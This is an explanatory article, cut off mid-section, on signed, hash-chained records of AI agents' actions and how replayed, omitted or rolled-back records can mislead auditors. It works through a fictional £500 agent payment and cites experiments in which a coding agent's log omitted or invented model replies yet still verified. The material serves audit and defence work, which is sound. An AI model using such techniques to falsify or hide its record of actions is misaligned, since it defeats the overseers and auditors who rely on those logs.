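# Replay of signed AI action records, and how hash chains and external indexes detect it

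## What a signed record of an AI agent's action contains and proves

A signed action record is a data object containing a claim that an AI agent took or attempted an action, with a digital signature over its bytes. An AI agent is software, usually built around a large language model, that acts on someone's behalf, for example by running commands, editing databases, sending messages or making payments. Some authors call the record a receipt. Anyone with the right public key can check who signed the record and whether it has changed since, but this check cannot show whether someone has already used it. Replay means presenting a genuine, unaltered record again as if it were new or belonged elsewhere. The three main ways to address it are a hash chain inside the log, an index or witness outside the log, and a check that rejects a repeated record before it takes effect.

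### Why people want records they can check

The company that runs an AI agent usually also writes the agent's log, and can edit it afterwards. Sahu (2026), in *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents*, says organisations now face the narrow question of what the agent did, on whose authority, and whether a person who distrusts the company can check its answer.

Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) give a consumer example of the problem in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*. A user asks an agent to book a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a non-cancellable business-class ticket. Any of the three agents may have made the mistake. Without records linking the request to each later step, the user cannot tell which one did or whom to ask for a refund.

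Companies that sell agents also want checkable logs, because their customers' security teams ask what an agent did with the customer's data, and the vendor's word alone is a weak answer. Brian Kuan, who wrote an open-source logging package for agents, told Zorz (2026), in *Halo-record*, that vendors adopt such logs "because it closes deals". Kuan also pointed to the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, where an autonomous agent took roughly 17,600 actions over five days and investigators could retrieve only some of its logs. Legal duties to keep logs, such as Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, add to the demand. *Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, by the maker of Vaara, an open format for receipts, argues that a longer and more detailed log does not help a reader who distrusts its writer.

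*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) audited sixteen agent frameworks for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it, and found none. Thirteen frameworks kept nothing of the kind, and the other three kept only an append-only log written by the framework itself.

### Hashes, key pairs and signatures

A hash function takes data of any length and returns a short string of fixed length, called the hash or digest. According to NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the US government's standard for signatures, an approved hash function should make it infeasible to find an input that produces a hash chosen in advance, or to find two different inputs with the same hash. In practice the hash works as a fingerprint of the data, so changing one letter of a long contract produces a different hash.

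A key pair consists of two mathematically linked values, a private key that the owner keeps secret and a public key that the owner can give to anyone. The owner signs a message with an algorithm that takes the private key and the message and returns a signature. Anyone with the public key can verify the signature with a second algorithm, which takes the public key, the message and the signature and returns "valid" or "invalid". Without the private key, nobody can feasibly make a valid signature for a new message. The signature depends on every byte of the signed message, so it fails verification if someone attaches it to a different one. Many schemes sign a hash of the message, but Ed25519, which Sahu's format and several rival formats use, takes the whole message as input.

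### One record, field by field

Sahu's specification is an Internet-Draft, a working document posted with the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the Internet's technical standards. It includes test vectors, worked examples that programmers can use to check their software's output against a known answer. The first vector is a complete record.

| Field | Value in the first test vector | What it holds |
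|---|---|---|
| `step_id` | `01J8Z7QX9K` | An identifier for this action, unique within its log |
| `action_id` | `kriya.gate.decision` | The kind of action |
| `params` | rule `npm-publish`, tier `approve`, class `publish` | Details of the action |
| `success` | `true` | Whether the action succeeded |
| `ts_ms` | `1755300000000` | The time in milliseconds since the start of 1970, here 15 August 2025, 23:20 UTC |
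| `actor` | agent `claude-code`, user `alice` | Which agent acted, and for whom (optional) |
| `public_key` | `8a88e3dd…` (64 characters) | The signer's public key |
| `signature` | `ab6afa75…` (128 characters) | The signature |

Every later record in a log has one more field, the hash of the record before it, which forms the hash chain.

The names suggest that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was about to publish a package to npm, the public registry for JavaScript code, when a gate matched the attempt to a rule that requires approval. The second test vector, dated twelve seconds later, records that alice approved. Neither record covers the publication itself. In the first, `success` most naturally means that the gate reached its decision, so it doesn't prove that the package was published.

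Other formats require more. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for systems that check agents' actions as they happen, requires the session's accumulated context, the policy that matched and the reason for the decision, the approver's identity if there was one, and the result of execution. The format in Figuera's *Notarized Agents* (2026) stores an action's input and output only as hashes. Sahu also recommends storing digests and identifiers rather than message bodies or file contents, because people keep these records for years and send them to outside auditors. The holder of such a record cannot read what the agent sent, and can only hash a candidate text and check whether the two hashes match.

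### Why the bytes need a fixed order

Sahu's records use JSON, a common text format for names and values. A JSON object means the same thing whatever the order of its names or the spacing between them, but changing either one changes the bytes that the signature algorithm works on. The signer and verifier therefore need a shared rule that turns each record into exactly one byte sequence, called its canonical form.

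In the first test vector, for example, the stored line lists the details as `rule_id`, `tier`, `class`, while the signed bytes have them as `class`, `rule_id`, `tier`. A signature check on the stored line would fail even though the record is genuine. Sahu puts the outer fields in the order of the table, with the previous record's hash, if there is one, after `actor`. Names inside `params` go in alphabetical order, and the signed bytes contain no whitespace or absent optional fields. They also exclude the public key and the signature, which cannot cover itself.

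Many competing drafts instead use a published rule, the RFC Editor's *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, which sorts the names throughout. Sahu keeps a separate rule because deployed software already signs records that way, and lists switching to JCS as an open issue.

A verifier that builds the bytes differently from the signer reports tampering where there was none, and a lax one may treat two different records as the same. Decimal numbers are a known source of mismatches because programs print them differently, so Sahu advises using whole numbers (cents instead of dollars, for example). A subtler problem is that Sahu's format lets anyone add fields beyond the signed set. Verifiers ignore those fields, so a passing signature check doesn't authenticate them.

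### What verification establishes

To check a single record, a verifier parses it, confirms that the required fields are present, rebuilds the canonical bytes and runs the signature algorithm with the public key in the record. The verifier then compares that key with a copy obtained through a separate channel, a step Sahu stresses is not optional. A forger could generate a new key pair, sign an invented action and enclose the matching public key, and the record would pass every check except this comparison. NIST makes the same point with an example in which anyone holding a consistent key pair signs a message and claims to be the President of the United States.

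If every step passes, the verifier knows that the holder of a particular private key signed exactly these bytes. Verification needs no network connection and no help from the company that ran the agent. Sahu's third test vector changes `alice` to `mallory` in the first record, and the signature check fails.

### Who acts, signs, keeps and checks

How much a verification result proves depends on whose key signed the record. Five roles are involved. The agent acts, the signer holds the private key, and the log keeper stores the records. The verifier checks the records without needing any secret. The enforcement point is the component an action must pass through, and it can refuse the action. One company may fill all five roles or share them with others.

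In Sahu's design, the enforcement point is also the signer. It runs beside the agent, which never holds the key. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which a separate component signs every call that needs a credential and writes a record each time it signs or refuses. A local file edit needs no credential, so it never passes through that component. The agent's runtime can report such an edit, and the record then carries a label identifying the runtime as the source.

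Figuera surveyed the rival schemes and found that many different parties hold the signing key. In the Agent Passport System, the executing agent signs the record. In Agent Receipts, the platform that runs the agent signs it. Pipelock uses a separate process beside the agent, though the operator still deploys that process. In Figuera's own protocol, Sello, the service that receives the agent's call signs, because it was present at the event and is outside the operator's control. Figuera concedes that services have no reason today to issue such receipts.

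Kühlewind and Birkholz keep the store of records logically separate from the agent. They argue that an agent recording itself may produce useful data but cannot, on its own, give a third party proof that the agent's side could not later deny. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, includes this concern in the definition of a checkable claim, which must identify the records that would settle it and who writes each one.

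### The standing of these formats

Nearly all of these formats are proposals. According to the IETF's *Internet-Drafts* page, anyone can write a draft, the opinions in it are the author's alone, and it has no formal status. A draft expires after at most six months unless its author renews it. Sahu's draft and the one by Kühlewind and Birkholz are both individual submissions, without IETF endorsement. As Zhao notes, capitalised words such as MUST in a draft are instructions to its implementers and create no legal duty. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind, Birkholz and Dingle asked the IETF for a session aimed at forming a working group on the subject. The request's document history shows that the IETF declined on 6 July 2026.

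Several authors also have a commercial interest in this work. Sahu is affiliated with a company called kriya native, and commercial software for macOS already uses the format. Kuan plans to fund the open-source package with a paid witness service. Attested Intelligence, another firm in Figuera's survey, has applied for a patent on its design. Farley (2026), in *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control*, proposes a competing format from a company called ScopeBlind. These interests are a reason for more caution about how much demand there is and how well the products work in use. They don't make the cryptography worse, since anyone can run the test vectors, and Sahu acknowledges that signing such records, chaining them and checking them offline were all known before.

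### What a valid signature leaves open

According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a signed record shows that the signer committed to its accuracy. It does not prove that the action happened, because a dishonest signer, or an intruder with the key, can sign an account of events that never took place. Dai and colleagues tried something close to this with aider, a coding agent that they fitted with a hash chain over its own record. The chain verified in all 28 runs, although they had made aider leave out a reply from the model in 14 of them and insert a sentence the model had never produced in the other 14.

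The signature also does not prove when the action happened. The `ts_ms` field comes from the signer's own clock, which anyone who controls the machine can set.

Valid signatures don't prove that a log is complete. In an invented case from Zhao, a firm's mail gateway shows four outgoing emails with attachments, but the agent's signed log shows only three. The log still verifies because every entry in it is genuine. Real records also have unintended gaps. SWE-agent, a widely used research agent, rejects certain replies from its model, such as those with several tool calls at once, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found this in 19 of 28 runs with one model.

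Finally, a signed record does not show whether it has been used before. Sahu defines verification as a function of only the records and the trusted key, so the same record gets the same verdict every time it is presented. Inspecting the bytes does not help either, because a copy of a digital record is identical to the original. Even signing the same content again produces the same signature, because Ed25519 is deterministic. The `step_id` is unique within its log, but a verifier can recognize a repeated identifier only if it has seen the earlier one or can look it up.

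Much of the writing on agents uses "replay" in a different sense from the security one. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a recorder for agents' sessions with five replay modes, ranging from read-only inspection to running the recorded command again with the model's stored answers. In *The Log is the Agent* (2026), replay rebuilds the state of a run from its log, and a strict mode compares the new events with the recorded ones and stops at the first difference. Running a recorded session again to check it is a tool for auditors, and is better called re-execution. NIST's glossary describes a replay attack as someone capturing authentication or access control information in transit and sending it again later to gain access or cause an unauthorised effect. With action records, the attacker resends the signed record itself.

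## Why a genuine signed record can be used twice

A repeated record always gets the same result from a signature check, because the check uses only the message, the signature and the public key. *EdDSA* (Josefsson and Liusvaara, 2017) gives the calculation for Ed25519. The verifier splits the signature into two halves, R and S, and hashes R, the public key A and the message together to get a number k. The signature is valid if S·B = R + k·A, where B is a fixed point on a curve that all Ed25519 users share. The equation has no term for the time of day or for messages the verifier has already seen, and a stronger signature algorithm would have the same gap.

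*A Taxonomy of Replay Attacks*, a 1994 paper by Syverson from the US Naval Research Laboratory, illustrates the problem using a bank transfer. Ann signs a request to move money and sends it to a machine that checks the signature and makes the transfer. Eve, who is listening, copies the request and sends it again later. She cannot sign as Ann, but she doesn't need to, because she only has to work out which of Ann's messages is the transfer request.

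Syverson also counts it as replay when Eve blocks the original message and sends it later. The recipient may never have seen the message before, so remembering old messages doesn't help. The recipient needs some way to tell that the message is late.

### What can show that a message is new

According to Abadi and Needham's *Prudent Engineering Practice for Cryptographic Protocols*, a recipient has to infer a message's freshness from something in the message, which the paper calls a "magic talisman". The sender must bind the talisman to the rest of the message, or an attacker could attach a new one to an old message. In a signed message, the sender does this by including the talisman in the signed bytes. It is usually a nonce, a counter or a timestamp.

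In the classic use of a nonce, the verifier picks a random number, sends it to the signer and accepts only a signed reply that contains it. A reply signed last week can't contain a number that the verifier picked today. The verifier has to remember the number until the reply arrives.

With a counter, the signer numbers its messages, and the verifier stores the highest number so far and refuses any message whose number isn't higher. Counters can also serve as challenges, but Abadi and Needham warn that an attacker can predict them. In their example, a computer includes a predictable number when it requests the time from a time server. An attacker first sends a request with a number the computer hasn't reached yet and saves the server's reply. When the computer reaches that number, the attacker delivers the saved reply, and the computer sets its clock back.

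A verifier that checks timestamps accepts a message only if its stated time is within a set age limit of the verifier's own clock. The sender's and verifier's clocks must agree much more closely than that limit, so security depends on whatever keeps them set. If Ann's clock runs an hour fast, a request she signs at noon carries the time one o'clock, and an attacker can send a copy at one o'clock that looks new. Even with perfect clocks, a verifier that keeps no list of recent messages will accept a second copy that arrives within the age limit.

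Replay is harder to detect in signed action records because people often read them long after the event. An auditor who opens a log a year later cannot have sent the signer a challenge before the action. The signer normally chooses the nonce in such a record, so, like a `step_id`, it helps only a reader who knows of the earlier copy. An age limit doesn't suit the auditor either, since the records are supposed to be old.

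### The Needham–Schroeder attack

The best-known example of replay comes from a protocol that Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published in 1978. It lets two parties, A and B, set up a secret key for a conversation with the help of a server that both trust. It uses shared-key encryption instead of signatures, but the problem is the same. The protocol has five messages:

1. A tells the server that it wants to talk to B, and includes a nonce.
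2. The server replies with A's nonce, a new conversation key and a sealed package for B. The package contains the conversation key and A's name, and only B and the server can open or make one.
3. A forwards the package to B.
4. B opens it and sends A a nonce of its own, encrypted with the conversation key.
5. A returns B's nonce plus one, encrypted with the same key.

A's nonce lets A check that the server's reply is new. B can't tell whether the package is new, because nothing in it depends on anything B has recently sent. *Timestamps in key distribution protocols*, by Dorothy Denning and Giovanni Maria Sacco, described the resulting attack in 1981. Suppose an attacker records the package from an old conversation and eventually obtains that conversation's key. The attacker sends the old package to B, who opens it, finds a genuine key from the server and replies with a nonce. The attacker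 uses the key to answer correctly, so B believes it is talking to A. B's nonce proves only that someone has just used the key, which may be years old.

Denning and Sacco's repair adds the time to the server's messages, including the package, so that B can reject an old package. It also makes messages 4 and 5 unnecessary. But relying on a clock has the weakness described above. The Security Protocols Open Repository's *Denning-Sacco shared key* describes an attack that Gavin Lowe published in 1997, in which someone sends B the same timestamped package twice in quick succession. B accepts both copies and thinks that A wants two conversations.

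*Authentication Revisited* introduces Needham and Schroeder's own answer to Denning and Sacco's criticism. B supplies a nonce at the start, and the server puts it in the package. This method needs no synchronised clocks, but it takes extra messages, and B has to take part before the server makes the key.

### A £500 payment in six records

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), an Internet-Draft dated 19 August, gives a complete example log. In it, a payment agent at a fictional company, Acme, sends £500 on 29 March 2026. The session lasts 1.21 seconds and produces six records.

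| Record | Time after 14:00 UTC | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000 s | The session starts |
| 2 | 0.150 s | The agent calls a sanctions-screening service |
| 3 | 0.295 s | The service replies "clear", using a list dated 29 March |
| 4 | 0.310 s | Approval under the payment policy, with a cost of £500 |
| 5 | 0.320 s | The call to the payment service, marked as successful |
| 6 | 1.210 s | The session closes, with a count of six records |

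Sanctions screening checks whether the law forbids payments to a person or company. A gateway separate from the agent writes the records. Each record has its own identifier, a random nonce, a timestamp and the session's identifier. A hash chain links all six records.

Sharif's draft makes signatures optional, and the example shows none. From here on, we assume that the gateway signs every record with its own key, as the draft recommends for a separate recorder. Someone could then misuse the genuine records in at least four ways without the gateway's private key.

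#### Duplicate entry: one payment looks like two

An attacker copies the payment record and adds the copy to the same log. The payment record holds only a hash of the payment's details, and the readable amount is in the approval, so a careful attacker would copy the approval too. The payment service is not involved. The victim is whoever counts payments from the log, such as an auditor or an accounting program.

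An employee who has stolen £500 could use the extra entry to explain the missing money. A company that charges customers for each completed action could bill for one action twice. The attacker needs write access to the log or to the copy that the auditor receives.

The copied record still has the original's identifier and nonce, and changing either would break the signature. Replaying a record therefore fools only a reader who checks signatures and adds up payments without looking for repeats. Checking each record's age wouldn't help, since the copy may be from the same second as the original.

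#### Stale evidence: yesterday's check supports today's payment

Suppose the authorities add the payee to a sanctions list overnight. Someone who wants the payment to go ahead copies the "clear" record from yesterday's session into today's instead of running a new check. If the approval step accepts it, Acme pays someone the law forbids it to pay. An auditor may later conclude from the same record that Acme screened the payee that day.

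An attacker needs an old record and a way to give evidence to whoever approves the payment. An agent that passes its tools' results to the approval step has both, so a software fault could cause it to replay a record without an outside attacker.

The old record's signed bytes contain warning signs: the session identifier, the time of the check and the date of the sanctions list. A careful approver would compare these with today's. Searching only today's session for repeated nonces would find nothing, because yesterday's nonce appears there only once. Sharif requires this search within a session when records come from untrusted sources, but makes a search across sessions optional.

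A "clear" result for a harmless payee could also be passed off as a check on a sanctioned one, even on the same day, because Sharif's format keeps the screened person's details out of the record for privacy. Record 3 contains the result "clear" but no name, and the only trace of the name is a hash of the request in record 2. Abadi and Needham recommend that a message name anyone whose identity is essential to its meaning. A hash of the name would be enough here, but only if the approver computes the expected hash and compares the two.

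#### Repeated approval: the service pays twice

In Sharif's example, the call to the payment service uses a bearer token, a credential that works for anyone who holds it, and only cites the approval's identifier. Suppose instead that the service accepts the signed approval itself as an order to pay. Anyone with a copy of the approval could then send it again and trigger a second payment of £500. The service would treat the repeat as a new order, and Acme would lose the money. The payee would be an obvious suspect because they would receive it.

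The attacker needs a copy of the approval and a connection to the payment service. Copies may be easy to get, since outside auditors hold them too. If the service makes a payment every time someone presents the approval, anyone who can read the log and connect to the service can make Acme pay again.

Payment systems for agents already use signed authorisations in a similar way. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), signed documents called mandates set out what the user wants, what is in the merchant's cart and how the user will pay. According to *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026), AP2 protects mandates with signatures, a link to a particular key and an expiry time, and agents use them without a person present. An expiry time alone does not prevent a mandate from being used twice before it expires. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026)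 describes an additional layer that uses a single-use nonce to tie together the mandates of one purchase, so that an earlier mandate cannot be used in a new transaction.

*Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2026) also documents the problem in a working system. Coinbase released x402 in May 2025 to let software pay for individual web requests. The buyer's software attaches a signed payment to its request, and the seller's server is supposed to supply the paid item once. Li and colleagues call the system replay-resistant if there is only a negligible probability that a server supplies anything for a payment message it has already accepted. On one live service, they gained access 248 times with a single payment. In their own tests, servers that kept no record of used payments granted access every time the payment arrived.

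In that case the seller loses because the money moves only once, whereas in the Acme example the payer loses because it moves twice. In both cases, the recipient acts on a valid authorisation without checking whether it has already done so.

#### Old log: an earlier state passes as the current one

Someone can also replay a whole log by presenting an older, internally valid version as the current one. This is called a rollback. Suppose an auditor asks for the latest records and receives only the first four, which show that a £500 payment was approved but include no record that it was sent. Acme's staff might then send the £500 again, or the person who supplied the log might use it to hide the payment.

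Someone could also show yesterday's complete session when the auditor asks for today's. It contains a clean check, an approval and a payment, all genuine. The auditor may notice the dates, but a program that only verifies signatures will accept the session.

The attacker has to control what the reader receives. The log keeper always has this control, and an intruder on the storage system or the network may too. Acme's own software could even be the victim, if it restores an old backup after a crash and concludes from it that a payment is still due.

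Sharif's closing record offers some protection, because a finished session should end with one and a log that stops at the approval looks incomplete. But a crash can leave the same gap, and an attacker who removes whole sessions from the end of a longer log leaves no unfinished session. Sahu concludes that detecting that records are missing from the end of a log requires information from outside it.

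### Reuse in another protocol

An attacker can also reuse a signature in a different system. Suppose Acme's gateway uses the same key to sign action records and orders to its bank. If the two formats are similar enough, the bank's software might read a record of a past payment as an order to make a new one. The signature would be valid, since the gateway did sign those bytes. A time limit wouldn't reliably help, because the record might be only a second old.

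The remedy, which cryptographers call domain separation, is to include a label for the protocol in the signed bytes. Abadi and Needham recommend that a recipient be able to tell which protocol and run a message belongs to, and its place in that run. In the Needham–Schroeder protocol, adding one to B's nonce has a similar purpose. Without it, an attacker could send B's own message 4 back to B, who might mistake it for A's answer. Abadi and Needham suggest that a plain label such as "N-S Message 4" would be clearer.

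Sahu's format has no such label. The signer signs the record's canonical bytes directly, and the draft lists a label as an open issue for a future version. Adding one would change the signed bytes, so today's verifiers would reject the new records.

*AIREP* (Abak, 2026) describes a format that already has labels. It uses separate record types for a decision, the instruction that follows, its execution and the observed effect. The signed bytes for a decision begin with the label `AIREP/0.2/sig/decision`, followed by the name of the signature algorithm and the record's hash. The label for an execution ends in `execution` instead. The verifier takes the label from the record's declared version and type, and does not try the others if the check fails. A signature on a decision to act therefore cannot pass as a signature on a report that the action took place.

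Abak builds the label into the message because plain Ed25519 has no separate input for one. Josefsson and Liusvaara define two variants, Ed25519ctx and Ed25519ph, that accept a "context" of up to 255 bytes alongside the message. The signer and the verifier must use the same context, or verification fails.

Labels work best when every system that uses the key has one. If Acme's gateway also signed arbitrary bytes for another purpose, an attacker might get it to sign bytes that begin with the AIREP label. A draft of the EdDSA specification, quoted in the CFRG mailing list's *Help with the use of contexts*, similarly calls occasional use of contexts very error-prone and says that all signature schemes available for a given purpose should support them. Using a separate key for each protocol also prevents the confusion, if verifiers know which key belongs to which protocol.

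A correct label does not stop someone from using a record twice in the same protocol. A copied AIREP decision has the same correct label as the original. Syverson argues more broadly that checking a message's age helps against messages from an earlier run, and naming the sender helps when an attacker sends a message back to its sender, but neither stops every kind of replay.

### Replays, retries and intended repeats

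Replay is easy to confuse with other events, some of them innocent. The table shows what the payment service in the Acme example might receive, again assuming it accepts signed approvals as orders to pay.

| Event | What the service receives | Signature check | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alteration | The approval, with £500 changed to £5,000 | Fails | Refuse |
| Forgery without the key | An invented approval | Fails | Refuse |
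| Forgery with a stolen key | An invented approval | Passes | Refuse, if the service can learn of the theft |
| Replay | An exact copy of a used approval | Passes | Do not pay again |
| Honest retry | An exact copy, sent because no reply arrived | Passes | Pay if the first attempt failed; otherwise return its result |
| Second intended payment | A new approval for the same payee and amount | Passes | Pay |

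Someone with a stolen signing key has little need for replay, since they can sign new approvals with new identifiers. Replay is mainly useful to the much larger group of people who can copy records but cannot sign them.

An honest retry can be byte-for-byte identical to a replay. Suppose the service pays the £500 but its reply gets lost. The agent cannot tell whether the payment went through, so it sends the approval again. The service does not have to distinguish a retry from an attack, because it should avoid paying twice in either case. The distinction matters more to someone investigating an alarm, because networks often lose replies, and a system that reports every repeated message as an attack will produce many false alarms. Logs have the same problem, because a program that forwards records to storage may send a batch twice when it gets no confirmation.

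Acme may owe the same supplier £500 twice, and a service that refuses any approval resembling an earlier one would then block a legitimate payment. The signed bytes of the two approvals need to differ, most naturally in an identifier. The agent's software should create a new identifier for each payment Acme intends and keep it when retrying that payment. If the software creates a new identifier for every attempt, a retry looks like a new payment and Acme may pay the supplier twice. The service will probably treat a new payment as a repeat if the software reuses an old identifier.

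Some actions are harmless to repeat. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026), a survey of how agents make transactions, recommends using such actions where possible, for example "set position to X" instead of "increase by X". Carrying out the first instruction twice in a row has the same result as carrying it out once, which programmers call idempotence. But if something else changes the position in between, repeating the old instruction undoes that change. A payment is naturally an "increase by X" instruction, so it needs an identifier.

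The same survey warns that honest software can also produce clashing nonces. If an agent, a human operator and an automatic process all send transactions from one account, two of them may choose the same nonce at the same moment. The survey recommends having a single component assign each account's nonces.

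## The case for a hash chain that anyone can check offline

A hash chain is the only one of the three main ways to address replay that needs nothing but the log and a trusted public key. Each record contains the hash of the record before it, so inserting a copy breaks the sequence at a point anyone can find. Sahu designed a format around this property so that an auditor can check the log without relying on any other service. Some agents run on networks with no outside connection, and in a dispute the auditor may have no reason to think an outside service is honest.

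Several other designers also want records that can be checked offline. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a system for running agents in which a third party who holds only the run's folder can check that every finished step passed its test. AuditWeave, a logging package for AI-assisted data work, keeps its chain in a single file. *AuditWeave* (2026) argues that a reviewer needs only that file and the checking routine to detect tampering. According to Figuera, Attested Intelligence sells bundles of chained receipts for offline checking, and its target markets include defence and industrial control.

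Sahu calls the format tamper-evident and warns implementers not to call it tamper-proof. The format lets people detect a change to the log but does not prevent one.

### From time-stamps to audit logs

Hash chaining goes back to Haber and Stornetta's *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, a 1991 paper on proving when someone created or last changed a document. As Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020) explains, the chain puts a growing set of documents in one fixed order. The company Surety has used the method since 1995 and has printed its current hash in the *New York Times*.

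In 1998 the cryptographers Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey applied the idea to audit logs. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, consider a machine that an attacker may one day capture, such as an electronic wallet that only occasionally contacts the bank's computer. They want the entries from before the capture to stay trustworthy. For entry number j, the machine computes three values:

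- `Y(j) = hash(Y(j−1), encrypted entry, entry type)`, the hash chain
- `Z(j) = MAC(A(j), Y(j))`, a tag that only someone with the secret key A(j) can make or check
- `A(j+1) = hash("Increment Hash", A(j))`, the key for the next entry

The machine then erases A(j). An attacker who takes over later finds only the current key and cannot reverse the hash function to recover an earlier one. The attacker can delete old entries but cannot write replacements, and the bank's computer, which has the first key, detects the gap at the next contact. Because the tag covers the chain value, checking one tag also checks every entry before it.

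This design isn't offline in Sahu's sense, because checking a tag takes a secret key. An outside reviewer can recompute the chain but must ask the trusted computer to check the tag. Digital signatures remove that step. Travis H.'s mailing-list post *Interesting bit of a quote* (2006) reproduces Kelsey's comment that Jason Holt had extended such logs to use signatures, "which makes them far more practical".

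Sahu's format uses signatures but doesn't change the signing key over time, so someone who steals the key can rewrite the log from any point and sign it again, including entries from long before the theft. In Schneier and Kelsey's design, the stolen key couldn't be used to forge those earlier entries.

### The linkage rule

Sahu and Sharif both use this rule for every record after the first:

`prev_hash(N) = SHA-256(record N−1)`

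Each record after the first contains the SHA-256 hash of the record before it, in a field called `prev_hash`. SHA-256 is a standard hash function whose output fits in 64 hexadecimal characters. In Sahu's test vectors, the hash of the first record begins `18a2a79a`, and the second record, in which alice approves the publication, contains that hash. Each signature covers the `prev_hash` field, so the signature on the approval also commits the signer to the first record, and the signature on the hundredth record commits the signer to the ninety-nine before it.

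The two drafts differ in what they hash. Sharif converts the previous record, including its signature, to canonical form and hashes the result. Sahu hashes the previous line exactly as stored, and says that every other linkage cited in Sahu's draft hashes either a canonical version or one without the signature.

Hashing the stored line lets two programs that produce different canonical forms still compute the same links. It also protects any extra fields that the signature leaves out, once another record follows. But storage software must keep every byte unchanged. If a program changes the spacing in the file, every signature stays valid but the links break, whereas Sharif's links would stay valid.

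Privacy law may require a company to erase a record, which is awkward in both formats. Sharif's solution is to replace the record with a "tombstone" that keeps its identifier, links and signature, and stores its original hash so that a validator can accept the mismatch in the next record. The old signature doesn't match the tombstone's contents, so a validator needs some other way to tell a lawful deletion from an attempt to hide a payment.

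### Checking a copied approval

Suppose someone wants Sahu's example log to show that alice approved twice. They copy line 2, the approval, and paste it as line 3. Sahu's verification procedure has six steps for each line.

| Step | Check | Result for the copied line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Parse the line as JSON | Passes |
| 2 | Look for the required fields and their types | Passes |
| 3 | Rebuild the canonical bytes | Gives the same bytes as line 2 |
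| 4 | Verify the signature | Passes |
| 5 | Compare `prev_hash` with the hash of the line before | Fails |
| 6 | Compare the public key with the trusted copy | Passes |

Step 5 fails because the copy contains the hash of line 1 but comes after line 2. Sahu requires the verifier to report the failure at that line, and not to skip the line or declare the whole log valid. A line that doesn't parse also counts as a failure, and the verifier then stops relying on the links after it.

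The position of the failure helps an investigator. If the log had continued after the original approval, a copy pasted directly after that approval would cause only one failure, at the copy. The next record would still pass, because the copy now before it has the same bytes as the original. A copy pasted elsewhere in the middle of the log usually causes two failures, one at the copy and one at the record after it.

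The format requires `step_id` values to be unique, but none of the six steps checks for repeats. The procedure can catch copies without that check.

### Why a valid chain contains no duplicates

In a log that passes Sahu's checks, no two lines can have the same signed content. To see why, suppose lines 5 and 9 did.

Lines 5 and 9 have the same signed content, which includes `prev_hash`. In a valid log, that value is the hash of both line 4 and line 8, so those lines must be identical, assuming nobody can find two different lines with the same SHA-256 hash. Identical lines contain the same link to the previous line, so lines 3 and 7 must also be identical, then lines 2 and 6, and finally lines 1 and 5. But lines 1 and 5 cannot be identical, because line 1 has no link and line 5 must have one, so the log is not valid.

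The same steps work for any pair. If lines j and k match and j is later, stepping back k − 1 times shows that line 1 is identical to line j − k + 1. Since j − k + 1 is at least 2, that line must contain a link, which line 1 does not have.

An attacker can't avoid this by disguising the copy with different spacing or an extra unsigned field. These changes make the line look different and leave its signature valid, but the signed content is still the same.

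The result applies only to the records and not to the events they describe, so if faulty software writes two separate records of one payment, both pass because each has its own link.

### Links inside and outside the signature

The proof works only if the signature covers the link. Otherwise, an attacker could give the copied record a new link without invalidating its signature.

Suppose an agent's tools sign their own records, R1, R2 and R3, without links, and a log keeper chains them afterwards, computing h1 from R1, h2 from h1 and R2, and h3 from h2 and R3. An attacker with write access adds a second copy of R2 and computes h4 from h3 and R2. The signature on R2 is genuine and h4 is correct, so every check passes. The proof fails at its first step because two identical records no longer need identical predecessors.

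A verifier can detect the copy here only because its identifier now appears twice. The verifier has to check the log for repeated identifiers, or compare whole records if they have no identifiers.

Some formats do not link each receipt to the previous one. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the authenticated part of a receipt consists of an identifier, the tool's name, hashes of the input and output, and the time. Anyone who wanted to chain these receipts would have to add the links separately. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management(AARM)* requires signatures that people can verify offline, but it does not require a receipt to include a link to the previous one.

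Other designs sign only parts of the chain. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) describes a proxy that checks an agent's calls against signed permissions. Mandato computes each link from the previous link and the new record, and periodically seals and timestamps a batch of records. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (Keita and Homan, 2026) describes K-Veritas, a tool in which a server signs the first record of an agent's session and, when the session ends, the final link.

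A seal of this kind fixes every entry before it, since inserting a copy among them later would change the sealed value. Until the seal is made, someone who can edit the log can add a copy and recompute the links, and the server will then sign the result. The entries have no signatures of their own, so that person could just as easily invent an entry. Racioppi acknowledges that the log is tamper-evident but not tamper-proof between checkpoints, and suggests shorter intervals or a second signer.

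A chain with no signature or secret key protects against even less. *BioFirewall*, a system that screens AI agents' genome designs for biological risks, keeps such a log by default. *BioFirewall* (2026) states that the chain detects accidents and tampering by people without special access, but that whoever controls both the log and the verifier can rewrite the log from any point and recompute the rest of the chain. The argument that one file and a checking routine are enough therefore holds only if nobody who can edit the file can also recompute its hashes.

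### Testing Sharif's four defences

In Sharif's format, a record's signature also covers its link. The draft lists four defences against replay: unique nonces, the hash chain, timestamps that never go backwards, and tokens from an outside time-stamping authority. The Acme payment session shows what each defence contributes, again assuming the gateway signs every record.

**Unique nonces.** A search of the session catches a second copy of the payment record but misses a record from yesterday's session.

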